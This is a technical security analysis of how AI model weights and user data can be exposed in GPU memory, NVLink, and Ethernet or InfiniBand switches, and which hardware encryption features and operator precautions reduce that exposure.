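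HBM also loses its contents soon after the power goes off, so a thief can't carry the weights away inside a stolen GPU. The attacker would have to open the package while the GPU is running, or modify the GPU first and wait for the operator to load a model. Modifying it first seems more practical, because the attacker could ruin several GPUs before succeeding with one. Attestation would probably not reveal the change, since it checks firmware and configuration, not whether someone has opened the package. Operators who face this kind of attacker should closely control deliveries and repairs, and inspect GPUs that return from off-site.

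The claim that in-package memory is safe depends on the attack looking difficult, and such judgments can become outdated. For example, the estimated cost of equipment for attacks on CPU memory fell about a thousandfold. The cost of attacking HBM is less likely to fall so steeply, because much of the difficulty lies in opening the package without breaking it, and cheaper recording equipment doesn't help with that. Gu and colleagues also cite research on electromagnetic signals from NVIDIA GPUs, which an attacker might be able to pick up without opening the package.

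An operator can reasonably rely on the package to protect against criminal groups and dishonest technicians, but not against the most capable states, which call for the tamper protection that the SL5 draft requires.

### Data left for the next tenant

A much cheaper attack is to rent a GPU after someone else and look for data they left in its memory. Memory keeps its contents until something overwrites them or the power goes off. With CC mode off, customers depend on the cloud provider and the driver to clear the memory between rentals.

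In CC mode, the reset that wipes the GPU's memory after a job also clears the registers and the small memories inside the processor. During a job, the driver can send commands to erase memory that a program has freed, though the signal that reports completion is unprotected.

Clearing HBM alone can leave data behind in the GPU's smaller memories. In January 2024, the security company Trail of Bits disclosed LeftoverLocals, a flaw in GPUs from AMD, Apple and Qualcomm that let one program read what another had left in the GPU's fast on-chip memory. On an AMD Radeon card running a model with 7 billion parameters, about 181 MB leaked per query, enough for the attacker to reconstruct the answer. NVIDIA's GPUs were not affected.

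A full wipe takes too little time to justify skipping it. At 8 TB per second, a B200 could overwrite its 183 GB in about 23 milliseconds, although a complete reset takes longer. The research on CC mode examined the wiping commands but did not measure how much data survives them. The operator can test this from a new VM, using the same known-pattern search as for host memory. Wiping also does not protect weights in use, which may stay in memory for months.

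Sharing a GPU at the same time is riskier than using it in turns. Gu and colleagues list earlier attacks that used shared caches, injected code, or weak separation in Multi-Instance GPU (MIG), NVIDIA's feature for dividing one GPU among several users. Most require the attacker and victim to share a GPU. According to Chrapek and colleagues, CC mode does not support MIG. NVIDIA's modes for confidential VMs assign whole GPUs, which prevents attacks that depend on sharing unless the attacker gets into the VM.

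### Bit flips and what they reveal

Rowhammer is an attack on the memory cells themselves. A program reads certain rows of memory so often that the electrical disturbance flips bits in neighboring rows, which may hold someone else's data. The attack changes data but does not by itself reveal it.

In 2025, researchers at the University of Toronto demonstrated the attack on an NVIDIA GPU for the first time and called it GPUHammer. They flipped eight bits on an RTX A6000, a workstation card with GDDR6 memory. A single flip was enough to cut an image model's accuracy from 80% to 0.1%. The damage is so large because of how computers store numbers. A common 16-bit format stores a weight as

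±1.*m* × 2^(*e* − 15)

where *m* holds the digits after the point and *e* is a five-bit exponent. Flipping the top bit of *e* from 0 to 1 adds 16 to the exponent and multiplies the weight by 65,536, so a weight of 0.02 becomes about 1,311. That one number can swamp everything else the layer computes.

In 2026, corrupting GPU memory became a way to read it. An attack called GPUBreach flips bits in the GPU's page tables, which record the memory each program may use. An ordinary GPU program can then change its own permissions and read other programs' GPU memory, including model weights. This attack also targeted a card with GDDR6 memory.

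GPUHammer also tested an A100, which has HBM, and found no flips, so these results don't show that HBM is vulnerable. Error-correcting code (ECC), which stores extra bits to repair single flips, makes both kinds of attack harder, but it can't repair every combination of several flips. NVIDIA advised customers to turn it on. On the A6000, ECC slowed AI models by up to 10% and used about 6% of the memory. Operators should keep ECC on, monitor the error counts, and avoid sharing a GPU between customers, because the attacker has to run a program on the victim's GPU.

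### Shuffling the weights

Jain and colleagues' CloakLM is designed to make a stolen copy of GPU memory hard to use. Working in software, it shuffles the weights within and between layers and scatters the memory pages that hold them, which breaks up the long continuous blocks that reveal where each layer begins. It also shapes PCIe traffic to leave less capacity for a thief. The serving software keeps a map of the rearranged weights so it can run the model as usual.

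The CloakLM paper reports close to normal speed and strong resistance to PCIe snooping and memory dumps in tests with Llama and Qwen models on several GPUs. Its stated goal is to make attacks harder rather than to provide secrecy, and that is the right standard for judging the system.

The weights are still plaintext. If the software scattered the example model in 2 MB pages, a common size on NVIDIA GPUs, the thief would have about 67,000 pieces, each with around a million readable weights. For a model fine-tuned from a public one, the thief could probably match each piece to the most similar part of the public version. A fully private model would be much harder to reassemble, but there is no proof that it would be too hard, because no secret key protects the values. The serving system's memory also holds the map, and anyone who obtains it can put the pieces back in order.

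CloakLM helps least when CC mode is off, which is when HBM is most exposed. The attacker with the easiest access is then someone who controls the host operating system or hypervisor, and Jain and colleagues exclude that attacker from their threat model. With CC mode on, the firewall already blocks most attacks from outside the VM, but CloakLM could make physically reading the memory somewhat harder. It would make sense as an extra layer there if tests on the operator's own system confirm that it adds little overhead, but it is a poor reason to leave CC mode off.

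## Protecting traffic between GPUs in one server or rack

GPUs that work on one model constantly exchange data over NVLink. If the eight GPUs in the training example were in one server, each would send 245 GB of gradients per step, or 368 GB of gradients and weights with full sharding. NVIDIA's Hopper GPUs send this data as plaintext even in their multi-GPU confidential mode. Blackwell GPUs encrypt it, but the customer then has to trust host software that controls the NVLink switches.

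### Hopper leaves NVLink unencrypted

In ordinary CC mode, a Hopper confidential VM gets a single GPU, and NVIDIA's operations guide lists direct access to another GPU's memory as unsupported. Models too large for one GPU need Protected PCIe, which works only on H100 and H200 servers with eight GPUs and four NVLink switches, all assigned to one VM. Traffic between the CPU and the GPUs still goes through encrypted staging buffers, but traffic between GPUs crosses NVLink as plaintext. When NVIDIA announced the mode, it said it had removed NVLink encryption to improve performance.

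Protected PCIe keeps the host out by having it hand over both the GPUs and the switches to one customer, so nobody else has a GPU connected to those switches. Attestation also covers the switches' configuration, which matters because a tampered switch could read everything that passes through it. According to the operations guide, a direct copy between two GPUs fails in this mode if it would have to go through host memory, which prevents one kind of accidental leak.

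None of this stops someone who can attach probes to the circuit board. In the NVIDIA forum thread *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode*, a respondent confirmed that a physical attack could compromise NVLink data but listed three practical obstacles. NVLink is proprietary, so equipment that records and decodes its signals is probably harder to get than the PCIe equivalent. The attacker would probably have to modify the circuit board to attach that equipment. The modification might slow the system or corrupt data, which the customer could notice. The respondent called Protected PCIe mode an explicit tradeoff between performance and security, made to meet customer demand.

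These obstacles would stop most dishonest technicians, but a state-backed group could build or steal a decoder. An H100 also has 18 NVLink connections, so a tap on one would catch only a fraction of the traffic. Protected PCIe is a reasonable choice for an operator who controls the building and watches the NVLink error counts, but it can't meet the SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues, which requires encryption between GPUs.

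### Blackwell encrypts it

The B200 and B300 have dedicated hardware for encrypting NVLink traffic, but software support came later. In August 2025, Nertney and Mandakolathur described a mode that assigns up to eight Blackwell GPUs to one confidential VM and encrypts NVLink, but NVIDIA's release notes from that month listed the B200 only for single-GPU use. In the forum thread *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, a user who assigned eight GPUs to a confidential VM found that NVLink did not show up. A later post confirmed that eight B200s worked with full NVLink encryption on the 590 driver.

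A speed test shows whether NVLink is working. Yin and Wang measured 510 GB per second between two B300s inside a confidential VM. With NVLink disabled, NCCL fell back to an ordinary network connection at about 10 MB per second. Moving the example's 140 GB of weights would take about a quarter of a second over NVLink and almost four hours over the fallback connection. A fast connection may still be unencrypted, so the operator should also check that the driver in the VM reports the encrypted multi-GPU mode.

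With encryption, a probe on the board captures nothing readable, and several customers can share the same switches more safely. On the B300 server that Yin and Wang tested, the host could divide the eight GPUs into partitions of one, two, four or eight. They ran two confidential VMs at the same time with two GPUs each, and each VM saw only its own GPUs. They also started two four-GPU VMs but did not run GPU programs across all four GPUs. A bug in the host's software prevented an eight-GPU test.

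NVIDIA's *Supported Platforms*, a draft page for its confidential-container design, is stricter about sharing, requiring the operator to put every GPU on a host into confidential mode and assign them all to one VM. A customer who doesn't want to share the switches with other tenants should ask for this arrangement, even if the hardware allows sharing.

### Rubin extends the protection to a rack

NVIDIA's Vera Rubin NVL72 rack has 72 Rubin GPUs and 36 Vera CPUs. NVIDIA says confidential computing covers the full rack, and VentureBeat reports that the rack encrypts every bus.

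The larger protected area matters because confidential traffic is slow and awkward once it leaves the server. A model with a trillion weights needs 2,000 GB for them, which is more than eight B200s can hold, so some of its activations would have to leave the server. With 72 GPUs, each would hold about 28 GB of the weights, and all the traffic between the GPUs could stay on NVLink.

Encryption also matters more in a rack than in a single server. In an eight-GPU server, NVLink runs through a circuit board, but in a rack it also runs through cables and connectors between trays. An attacker might be able to reach these without modifying a board, which would weaken one of the obstacles described in the forum answer.

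The product descriptions are too general to replace a security specification. A buyer still needs to know which software release enables the protection, whether customers can share a rack, and how much the protection reduces speed.

| Mode | GPUs in one protected group | NVLink traffic | Who controls the switches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, CC mode | 1 | Not available | Not applicable |
| Hopper, Protected PCIe | 8 | Plaintext | The customer's VM |
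| Blackwell, multi-GPU CC mode | Up to 8 | Encrypted | The host |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | 72, as announced | Encrypted, as reported | Not specified |

### Whether the switch can read the data

Two GPUs on NVLink usually communicate through a switch. The switch could forward encrypted data that only the receiving GPU can read, or decrypt and re-encrypt each packet, as a MACsec switch does. NVIDIA's white paper, its 2026 post on CC mode, and the forum answers do not establish which method Blackwell uses.

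The white paper describes AES-GCM encryption engines on every path in and out of the GPU. This suggests that data leaves the GPU encrypted, but the switch could still have a key.

Asad and Grunseid found that CC mode on the B200 blocks multicast, which lets a switch copy one packet to several GPUs. The restriction would make sense if each pair of GPUs shared a key that the switch didn't have, but that isn't the only possible explanation. NVIDIA's operations guide also lists multicast as unsupported in Protected PCIe, where the switches handle plaintext. The restriction there must have another reason, which could also apply to Blackwell.

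Blackwell more likely encrypts traffic all the way from GPU to GPU than decrypts it at the switches. The best evidence is who controls the switches. On Hopper, where they handle plaintext, NVIDIA gives them to the customer's VM and includes them in attestation. On the B300, the host keeps control of them. If those switches could decrypt the traffic, plaintext would be present in devices run by the party that CC mode is supposed to shut out. This is an inference from the design, so a buyer who distrusts the host should get a written answer from NVIDIA.

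The same reasoning is weaker for Rubin because NVIDIA's descriptions don't specify who controls the switches. If NVIDIA supported summing gradients in the switches in CC mode, that would strongly suggest that the switches could read the gradients.

### What NVLink encryption costs

Asad and Grunseid measured four B200s with CC mode on and off. Their copy tests used either the GPU's copy engines or its computing cores. They also tested an all-reduce and an all-to-all, in which every GPU sends different data to every other GPU.

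| Test | CC off | CC on | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy engines, reading | 9,170 GB per second | 8,070 GB per second | 12% lower |
| Copy engines, writing | 9,292 GB per second | 8,278 GB per second | 11% lower |
| Computing cores, reading | 9,388 GB per second | 7,693 GB per second | 18% lower |
| Computing cores, writing | 8,591 GB per second | 7,017 GB per second | 18% lower |
| All-reduce | 185 GB per second | 156 GB per second | 16% lower |
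| All-to-all | 149 GB per second | 130 GB per second | 13% lower |
| Delay for a small write | 3.7 microseconds | 14.5 microseconds | About 4 times as long |

Asad and Grunseid list the loss for both the all-reduce and the all-to-all as 10%, but the speeds they report imply losses of 16% and 13%. The higher figures are safer for planning. The copy speeds are too high for a single connection, since a B200 can send at most about 900 GB per second over NVLink. They look like totals for the 12 pairings of sender and receiver. If so, one pair reading through the copy engines would reach about 764 GB per second with CC mode off and 673 with it on.

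The delay for small writes is a particular problem for mixture-of-experts models, because the parameters a token needs are often on other GPUs. Asad and Grunseid attribute the delay to NVLink encryption, but part of it may come from sending the command, since the increase of 10.8 microseconds is close to the 12 microseconds that CC mode adds to a kernel launch on a single GPU. If so, recording commands in a CUDA graph would reduce the delay.

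Training on eight B200s lost 10% to 13%, so a ten-day run would take a little over eleven days. Asad and Grunseid tested a conventional model with 41 billion parameters and a mixture-of-experts model with about 43 billion, and attribute the whole loss to encrypted traffic between GPUs. For this to be true at the all-reduce speeds in the table, the GPUs would have to spend at least half of each step waiting for one another:

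185 / 156 ≈ 1.19, so an all-reduce takes 19% longer

0.10 / 0.19 ≈ 0.53 of the step

That is possible if each layer is split across all eight GPUs, because the GPUs then exchange data several times per layer. Otherwise, small messages or slower kernel launches must cause some of the loss. An operator whose GPUs spend little time waiting should expect a smaller slowdown.

Text generation often loses less throughput. The GPUs exchange activations for the whole prompt at the start, then for one new token at a time. During that second stage, reading the weights from memory takes up much of the time. Asad and Grunseid tested MiniMax-M2.7, a mixture-of-experts model with 229 billion parameters, on eight GPUs with 1,024-token prompts and 32 simultaneous requests. CC mode reduced throughput by 14.4% when answers were 256 tokens long and by about 1% when they were 2,048 tokens long. Other runs with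 the longer answers lost between 2.8% and 4.8%, so a few percent is a safer estimate than 1%.

Splitting a model across fewer GPUs reduces the performance loss. On four GPUs, the same model lost 1.5% and still delivered 94% of the eight-GPU throughput. For long prompts, the loss also depends on how the operator splits the model. With attention (the part of each layer that relates tokens to one another) split across two GPUs, the loss rose from 9.0% at 4,000 prompt tokens to 14.5% at 32,000. In a different model that kept each attention calculation on one GPU, the loss fell from 11.1% to 1.9%. Both tests used short answers and some slower settings to isolate the effect, and the models differ, so the direction of these results is more reliable than their size.

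### What the tenant cannot verify on a B300

Before a confidential VM starts on a B300 server, a host program called Fabric Manager divides the GPUs into partitions and programs the switches' routing tables, which determine where each packet goes. According to Yin and Wang, the customer can check evidence from Intel TDX, each GPU's attestation report and confidential mode, and the layout and health of the NVLink connections as they appear from inside the VM. The customer cannot check which version of Fabric Manager is running, how the operator configured it, or what is in the routing tables.

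Customers using Protected PCIe on Hopper can verify the switches but have to send plaintext through them. Customers using Blackwell's B300 send encrypted data, but only the host can see how the switches are configured.

How much a dishonest operator gains from this depends mainly on who has the keys. Neither NVIDIA nor Yin and Wang describe an attack, so the comparison below is an inference from how encryption works.

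| What the operator does | If only the GPUs have keys | If the switches have keys too |
|---|---|---|
| Copies traffic in a switch | Gets encrypted data, its size and its timing | Could get weights, gradients and activations |
| Reroutes traffic to another GPU | That GPU can't decrypt it, and the job probably fails | The switch could encrypt it again for the wrong GPU |
| Changes or replays packets | The receiving GPU should reject them | A tampered switch could change data before encrypting it again |
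| Drops or delays packets | The job slows or stops | The job slows or stops |

The entry about changed or replayed packets assumes that NVLink uses the same tags and counters as the encrypted PCIe traffic.

If the switches have keys, the operator could steal the model's weights as they cross NVLink. At the 510 GB per second that Yin and Wang measured, all 140 GB could cross in 0.27 seconds, and the weights would fit in the memory of a single B300. The job would have to be sending weights, as it does with full sharding, and the operator would have to copy the traffic without interrupting the job.

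Even if only the GPUs have keys, an operator can learn something about the work from the sizes of messages. At the example model's 16 KB of activations per token, an operator who sees 67 MB pass from one GPU to the next can work out that the prompt was about 4,100 tokens long. With a mixture-of-experts model, the amount of data sent to each GPU shows how heavily the prompt used the experts there, which might hint at its language or subject. This is much less valuable than the prompt itself, but a customer with very sensitive queries may want to batch requests or pad them to a standard size.

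A more serious risk is that the operator might add another GPU to the customer's encrypted group. The extra GPU would receive a valid key, so it could read the traffic without breaking the encryption. This should be impossible if the VM distributes the keys itself, and only to GPUs whose attestation it has checked. If Fabric Manager decides which GPUs receive keys, the customer still has to trust the host with the data. The published descriptions don't explain how Blackwell distributes NVLink keys, so a buyer should ask NVIDIA which component does it and how a GPU proves that it belongs to the group.

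The gap matters less to a company that runs its own hosts. NVIDIA's documentation describes one such arrangement for AI labs, in which the customer controls the host and all its software. The customer trusts its own administrators but not the owner of the data center. The company can then inspect Fabric Manager, although a dishonest employee could still misuse it.

Yin and Wang suggest moving Fabric Manager into a VM that customers can attest and keeping signed records of the routing tables. They also advise cloud providers to disclose the current dependence on the host. In the meantime, renting the whole server keeps other customers off its switches but doesn't restrict the operator.

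### UALink and AMD's racks

UALink is an open standard for connecting accelerators through switches, supported by AMD and other companies as an alternative to NVLink. Its specification includes a security layer, UALinkSec, which encrypts and authenticates traffic between accelerators. Hopper's NVLink lacks this protection in Protected PCIe mode.

A standard can include a feature that a particular rack doesn't use. VentureBeat's article on AMD's Helios rack is a market comparison with Rubin and can't establish what security AMD guarantees. Helios carries UALink traffic over Ethernet switches, so the buyer needs to know whether UALinkSec or an equivalent works over those switches.

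AMD, like NVIDIA, should be able to say whether encryption is on by default, which chips have the keys, and whether a customer can attest the software that programs the switches. Without written answers for the exact rack and software version, an operator should plan as if data between the GPUs were plaintext.

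## Closing the gap inside Ethernet and InfiniBand switches

Data that leaves a server or rack passes through network switches. MACsec encrypts it on the cables, but each switch decrypts it before routing it. A packet stays in a switch for only microseconds, so a single snapshot of the switch's contents reveals very little of a model. But someone who controls the switch can keep copying packets, and 140 GB of weights can pass through in a fraction of a second.

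### Following one frame

Sending the 67 MB of activations for the medical prompt from one server to another takes about 16,400 packets at 4 KB of data each, or four packets for each token of the prompt.

Each packet arrives at the switch in an encrypted Ethernet frame. Only the Ethernet header, the MACsec tag and sometimes a network label are readable. According to Extreme Networks' *MACsec Operation*, the switch then decrypts the frame, recalculates its integrity code, and discards the frame if the code doesn't match.

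The encryption hardware may be in the main switch chip or in the PHY, a smaller chip that handles the signal at the port. Keysight's *MACsec Hardware Testing* (2020) reports that manufacturers build it into both. If it is in the PHY, plaintext also crosses the circuit board between the two chips.

The switch chip then reads the packet's headers to choose an output port. Cisco divides some of its chips into slices that each control a group of ports (Cisco, 2025). The input side of one slice passes the packet through an internal connection to the output side of another. The packet waits in a buffer if the output port is busy. The switch then gives it new Ethernet addresses, encrypts it with the next cable's key, and sends it on.

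| Stage | What is readable | Who could read it |
|---|---|---|
| Incoming cable | Ethernet addresses, size and timing | Anyone with a tap |
| Board between PHY and switch chip, if the PHY decrypts | The whole packet | A technician with suitable probes |
| Header lookup | The whole packet, although the chip normally needs only the headers | Whoever controls the switch, using its filtering and capture features |
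| Packet buffer | The whole packet | Whoever controls the switch, if it can capture waiting packets |
| Mirror port | A full copy of the packet | Whoever receives the copies |
| Outgoing cable | Ethernet addresses, size and timing | Anyone with a tap |

*MACsec Enhanced*, a proposal by Bidgoli, Clayton and colleagues (2026) to the IEEE group responsible for MACsec, explains that intermediate switches can avoid this decryption if they forward frames using only Ethernet addresses and labels that MACsec leaves readable. But large AI clusters usually route packets by IP address, which MACsec encrypts. Switches must decrypt routed frames and encrypt them again, as Allied Telesis' *MACsec Feature Overview Guide* confirms.

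An operator should also check whether the switch supports MACsec. NVIDIA advertises it for its 51.2 Tb/s Spectrum-4 chip, but TechInsights' *Nvidia Reveals 51Tbps Ethernet Switch* reports that only a quarter of the ports have it. Cisco offers a chip with full-speed MACsec on every port. Arista's *7060X6 Series 800G Data Center Switches*, the data sheet for a family of switches aimed at AI clusters, doesn't list MACsec among the security features, and neither does the data sheet for the next generation, *7060XE7 Series 1600G Data Center Switches*. An operator whose switches lack MACsec needs another form of encryption even to stop a cable tap.

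Where MACsec is available, it uses little bandwidth. It adds up to 32 bytes to a frame, which is less than 1% for a frame with 4 KB of data. The overhead is proportionally larger for small frames, and Keysight (2021) warns that the extra processing may also reduce a switch's throughput when it handles small frames at full load.

### How a switch makes copies

Port mirroring sends a copy of one port's traffic to another port, usually to help engineers diagnose faults. An attacker can use the same feature to collect plaintext. Nokia's *Mirroring consideration* (2026) states that its equipment copies each packet before the MACsec engine encrypts it, so all mirrored packets are in clear text. Bidgoli and colleagues list mirroring decrypted traffic to an unprotected port among the risks of hop-by-hop encryption.

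Arista's 51.2 Tb/s switches can run four mirroring sessions at once and select which packets to mirror by address or port number. They can also copy traffic when a port is congested, and they include tcpdump, a standard program for recording packets. The newer 102.4 Tb/s switches can also send mirrored packets to their own CPU. None of these features is a security flaw, and engineers need some of them to keep a cluster running.

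Telemetry reveals much less. Counters show how much data each port carries, but not the contents. Packet sampling records some contents. With sFlow, a common sampling method, a switch typically copies the first 128 bytes of a small share of packets, which leaves about 70 bytes of data per sample after the headers. If 140 GB of weights crossed the switch in 4 KB packets and the switch sampled one packet in 10,000, the samples would contain about 240 KB of weights. That is far too little to rebuild the model, but a server that collects samples of unencrypted prompts or training text could still expose readable fragments.

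An attacker who controls the switch may also be able to read data on the cables. In the designs that Keysight describes, system software distributes the keys that the MACsec hardware uses. Someone who controls that software might be able to take the keys and decrypt traffic recorded from a cable tap. Turning off mirroring is therefore a sensible precaution against careless or dishonest use, but it won't stop someone who can turn it back on.

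### Twenty-six microseconds

Arista lists a 165 MB packet buffer for its 51.2 Tb/s switches. *Broadcom Tomahawk 5 Architecture* gives almost the same figure, 165.2 MB, for the Broadcom chip of that speed. At full rate, the switch moves 6.4 TB per second, so a full buffer drains in

165 MB / 6.4 TB per second ≈ 26 microseconds

The buffer can hold only about one part in 850 of the example model's weights. It could hold all the activations for the medical prompt twice over, so even a brief look could be serious for a user's text. But the size of the buffer says little about what an attacker can collect over time. At the same rate, all 140 GB of weights could pass through the switch in

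140 GB / 6.4 TB per second ≈ 22 milliseconds

A single 800 Gb/s mirror port sends 100 GB per second, so it could deliver a copy of the weights in 1.4 seconds.

Faster switches don't help. The 102.4 Tb/s generation has larger buffers, but the data passes through them twice as fast.

| Switch or chip | Capacity | Buffer | Time to drain a full buffer | Time for 140 GB to pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
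| Broadcom Tomahawk 4 | 25.6 Tb/s | 114 MB | 36 microseconds | 44 milliseconds |
| Broadcom Tomahawk 5 | 51.2 Tb/s | 165 MB | 26 microseconds | 22 milliseconds |
| Arista 7060XE7 | 102.4 Tb/s | 267 MB | 21 microseconds | 11 milliseconds |
| NVIDIA Spectrum-6 | 102.4 Tb/s | 160 or 256 MB | 12.5 or 20 microseconds | 11 milliseconds |

The Spectrum-6 row has two buffer sizes because NVIDIA's manual gives 160 MB per chip in its introduction and 256 MB on its specifications page. The difference doesn't affect the security conclusion. On the newer Arista switch, a mirror port running at 1.6 Tb/s could copy the weights in 0.7 seconds.

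These times assume that the weights cross the switch at full speed, which depends on the job. In the fully sharded training example, each server sends seven eighths of the weights during the forward pass, which takes a 400 Gb/s network card at least 2.45 seconds. One 800 Gb/s mirror port could carry copies from two such cards, enough to collect every weight in a single training step. With plain data parallelism, the same port would mostly collect gradients.

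The attacker also needs somewhere to store the copies. A compromised server on the same switch would work because its host memory could hold 140 GB. The switch may also have enough room, since Arista's 51.2 Tb/s models have 240 GB of flash storage. Its CPU can only record traffic much more slowly than the ports carry it, but an attacker with lasting access can take longer. At an assumed 100 MB per second, recording 140 GB would take about 23 minutes. Getting the file out of the building could take much longer, especially under the bandwidth cap that the SL5 draft requires.

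How much traffic a switch carries also depends on its position. A switch that is a server's only connection to the network carries everything the server sends. Higher up, traffic divides among many switches. *Ultra Ethernet's Design Principles and Architectural Innovations* (Hoefler, Schramm and colleagues, 2025) describes an example network of 64 endpoints with 16 equal paths between distant ones. If a server picks a path at random for each packet, a switch at the top of this network carries only a sixteenth of the traffic between two distant servers.

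Repeated transfers wear down that protection. In the sharded example, the weights cross the network twice per step. After *n* transfers, the share of the weights on one connection that a top switch has seen at least once is, on average,

1 − (15/16)ⁿ

This reaches 99% after 72 transfers, or 36 training steps. The pieces would come from slightly different versions of the model, which matters less late in training. An attacker who watched several connections would need fewer steps.

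### Evidence that attackers reach network devices

State-backed groups already break into routers and switches. In August 2025, the US National Security Agency, the FBI and agencies from a dozen other countries published a joint advisory on Chinese state-backed groups that had broken into telecommunications, government, transport and military networks. The groups modified routers to keep long-term access and used the routers' own packet-capture features to collect administrators' login traffic. The agencies said the attackers had succeeded with publicly known flaws, and that investigators had not seen them use unknown ones.

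That same month, the FBI warned that a unit of Russia's security service, the FSB, was exploiting a Cisco flaw disclosed in 2018. The FBI had seen the unit collect configuration files from thousands of network devices belonging to US organizations. On some devices, the unit changed the configuration to give itself access. A stolen configuration file could also weaken MACsec. In the setup that Extreme Networks describes, administrators enter a long-term key on both switches in advance. If the file contains that key in recoverable form, a thief who has also recorded the exchange that set up the link can work out the keys that encrypt the traffic.

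In September 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency ordered federal agencies to check their Cisco firewalls for a related problem. Attackers had altered the memory that starts the device, and their access survived reboots and software upgrades. Reinstalling the software on a compromised device may therefore not be enough, and the operator may have to replace it.

Most of these cases involved routers and firewalls connected to outside networks. The switches inside a training cluster are usually harder to reach, and none of the advisories describes attackers copying a model from one. A 2024 case is closer because it involved Cisco Nexus switches, which are common in data centers. The security company Sygnia found that a China-linked group it calls Velvet Ant had installed custom malware on them. The attackers already had administrator credentials and used a flaw to get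 from the switch's restricted command line to the underlying operating system, where ordinary monitoring was much less likely to detect them.

Switch encryption can also fail without anyone taking over the switch. Cisco's CloudSec feature encrypts traffic between data centers, using Nexus 9000 switches at each end. In July 2023, Cisco disclosed that an attacker positioned between two sites could intercept this traffic, break the encryption, and read or change the data. NIST's *CVE-2023-20185 Detail*, the flaw's entry in the US vulnerability database, attributes it to Cisco's implementation of the ciphers. Cisco classified the weakness as the use of insufficiently random values.

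Cisco released no fix for the CloudSec flaw and said it would not. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *High-Severity Vulnerability in Cisco Nexus 9000 Series Fabric Switches* (2023) lists two fixed-configuration switch models and one line card as affected, with no workaround. An operator could buy suitable hardware, turn on encryption, see it running, and still have readable traffic on the cable. Also encrypting the data end to end would have kept it unreadable when CloudSec failed. CloudSec is a different feature from MACsec, so the flaw doesn't show that MACsec is weak.

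### What end-to-end encryption hides

Even when network cards encrypt traffic end to end, switches must be able to read enough of each packet to deliver it and to spread traffic over the available paths. The main end-to-end protocols differ in how much they leave readable.

| Protection | Hidden from switches | Still visible | Switch functions it disrupts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MACsec on every link | Nothing | Everything | None |
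| IPsec | Contents and transport headers, including port numbers | IP addresses, connection number, packet counter, size and timing | Load balancing and filtering by port or RDMA connection |
| PSP | Contents and usually the original transport headers | IP addresses, an outer UDP header, connection number, size and timing | Filtering and load balancing that use the hidden headers |
| Ultra Ethernet's security layer | Contents and transport headers, unless the operator leaves some readable | IP addresses, a path-selection number, security fields, size and timing | Inspection of hidden headers and contents |

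All three end-to-end options also prevent ordinary switches from adding up gradients.

Semiconductor Engineering describes IPsec as the option for RoCE, the protocol that most Ethernet clusters use for direct memory transfers between servers, but IPsec causes a problem for load balancing. Switches normally choose a path by calculating a number from a packet's addresses and ports. If IPsec hides the ports, packets between the same two cards may all take the same path. Hoefler and colleagues calculate that two randomly chosen routes collide 25% of the time with four paths and 6.25% of the time with 16. When routes collide, each flow gets half the bandwidth, and the problem can last as long as the paths stay fixed. Wrapping the IPsec packet in a UDP header with a changing port number restores some of the variation that switches use to spread traffic across paths.

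More specialized load balancing is harder to preserve under encryption. Arista's Cluster Load Balancing uses RDMA queue pairs, the numbered endpoints of direct memory transfers, to place large flows on different paths, but standard IPsec encrypts those numbers. A buyer who plans to use both should test them together, because the cluster could lose performance even if the encryption itself is fast.

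PSP, Google's open protocol for encryption in network cards, puts the encrypted packet behind a new UDP header so that switches can use the outer port number for load balancing. The operator can leave the beginning of the original transport header readable, which may help with troubleshooting but gives a compromised switch more information about which programs are communicating. PSP also lets cards derive keys as needed instead of storing one for every connection. The IETF draft *EESP Stateless Encryption* (2026) would bring a similar approach to IPsec for large computing clusters.

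The Ultra Ethernet Consortium designed its Transport Security Sublayer (TSS) for switches that the operator doesn't trust. TSS can encrypt the message and nearly all the transport information, leaving unencrypted a number that switches use to spread packets across paths. It also authenticates the IP addresses, so the receiving card can detect changes to them. Hoefler and colleagues, who helped write the specification, say operators can choose to encrypt less to make the network easier to monitor. TSS is also optional, so buying Ultra Ethernet equipment doesn't guarantee encryption, and an audit needs to check both whether TSS is on and what it encrypts.

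By design, TSS doesn't authenticate two signals that switches have to change. One is a mark that warns of congestion. The other is packet trimming, in which a congested switch cuts off a packet's contents and forwards only the headers, so the receiver can request the data again right away. A compromised switch could fake either signal to slow the job down, but this wouldn't let it decrypt anything. The specification also prevents a trimmed packet from opening a new connection.

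Key sharing creates a larger risk. In TSS, all the cards in a secure domain have the same master key. They can derive a different key for each sender, but so can anyone else with the master key. An attacker who controls a switch and steals the master key from one card can decrypt the whole domain's traffic. Giving each job its own domain, one of the arrangements the designers describe, limits the damage.

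The Ultra Ethernet Consortium's *UE Specification 1.0.3 release notes* (2026) list only one change to the security layer (TSS) in July's version, a clarification of how to create a value used in encryption, and the basic division of trust is unchanged. Rambus, a chip-design company that sells TSS technology, says in Semiconductor Engineering that manufacturers will add TSS to network cards with 800 Gb/s and 1.6 Tb/s ports. A buyer should ask for a demonstration on the exact card and driver, because a card can use Ultra Ethernet's transport without encrypting anything.

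Bidgoli and colleagues propose to reuse MACsec hardware for end-to-end encryption. The IP header would stay readable, so intermediate routers could forward packets without decrypting them. Many existing chips could support this with a software upgrade. However, if a router spreads one flow over several ports, the ports' encryption engines have to share a key without ever reusing a packet number, which would break AES-GCM. Bidgoli and colleagues are still looking for the best way to coordinate the engines. The proposal also leaves the IP header unauthenticated, so a compromised router could change it. It is more relevant to future equipment than to a cluster that needs protection today.

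None of these options hides how much data two servers exchange, or when. As with encrypted NVLink traffic, an observer can use this to estimate the length of a prompt or an answer. The traffic pattern can also show which servers are training together and whether they exchange data in a ring. This information could help an attacker choose a target, but it's far less valuable than the weights.

### InfiniBand's keys control access

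InfiniBand's several kinds of "key" control who may use a connection or a region of memory, but none of them encrypts data.

| InfiniBand key | Length | What it controls |
|---|---|---|
| Partition key | 16 bits | Which devices may communicate with each other |
| Queue key | 32 bits | Which senders may use certain message queues |
| Remote memory key | 32 bits | Who may read or write a region of another server's memory |
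| Management key | 64 bits | Who may change a device's network settings |

Partition keys help keep customers apart. The subnet manager, the software that configures an InfiniBand network, assigns each device to one or more partitions, and devices reject packets from partitions they don't belong to. But a partition key is a number in a readable header. An attacker who controls a switch can read both the key and the model data in the same packet, and one who controls the subnet manager can change the partitions.

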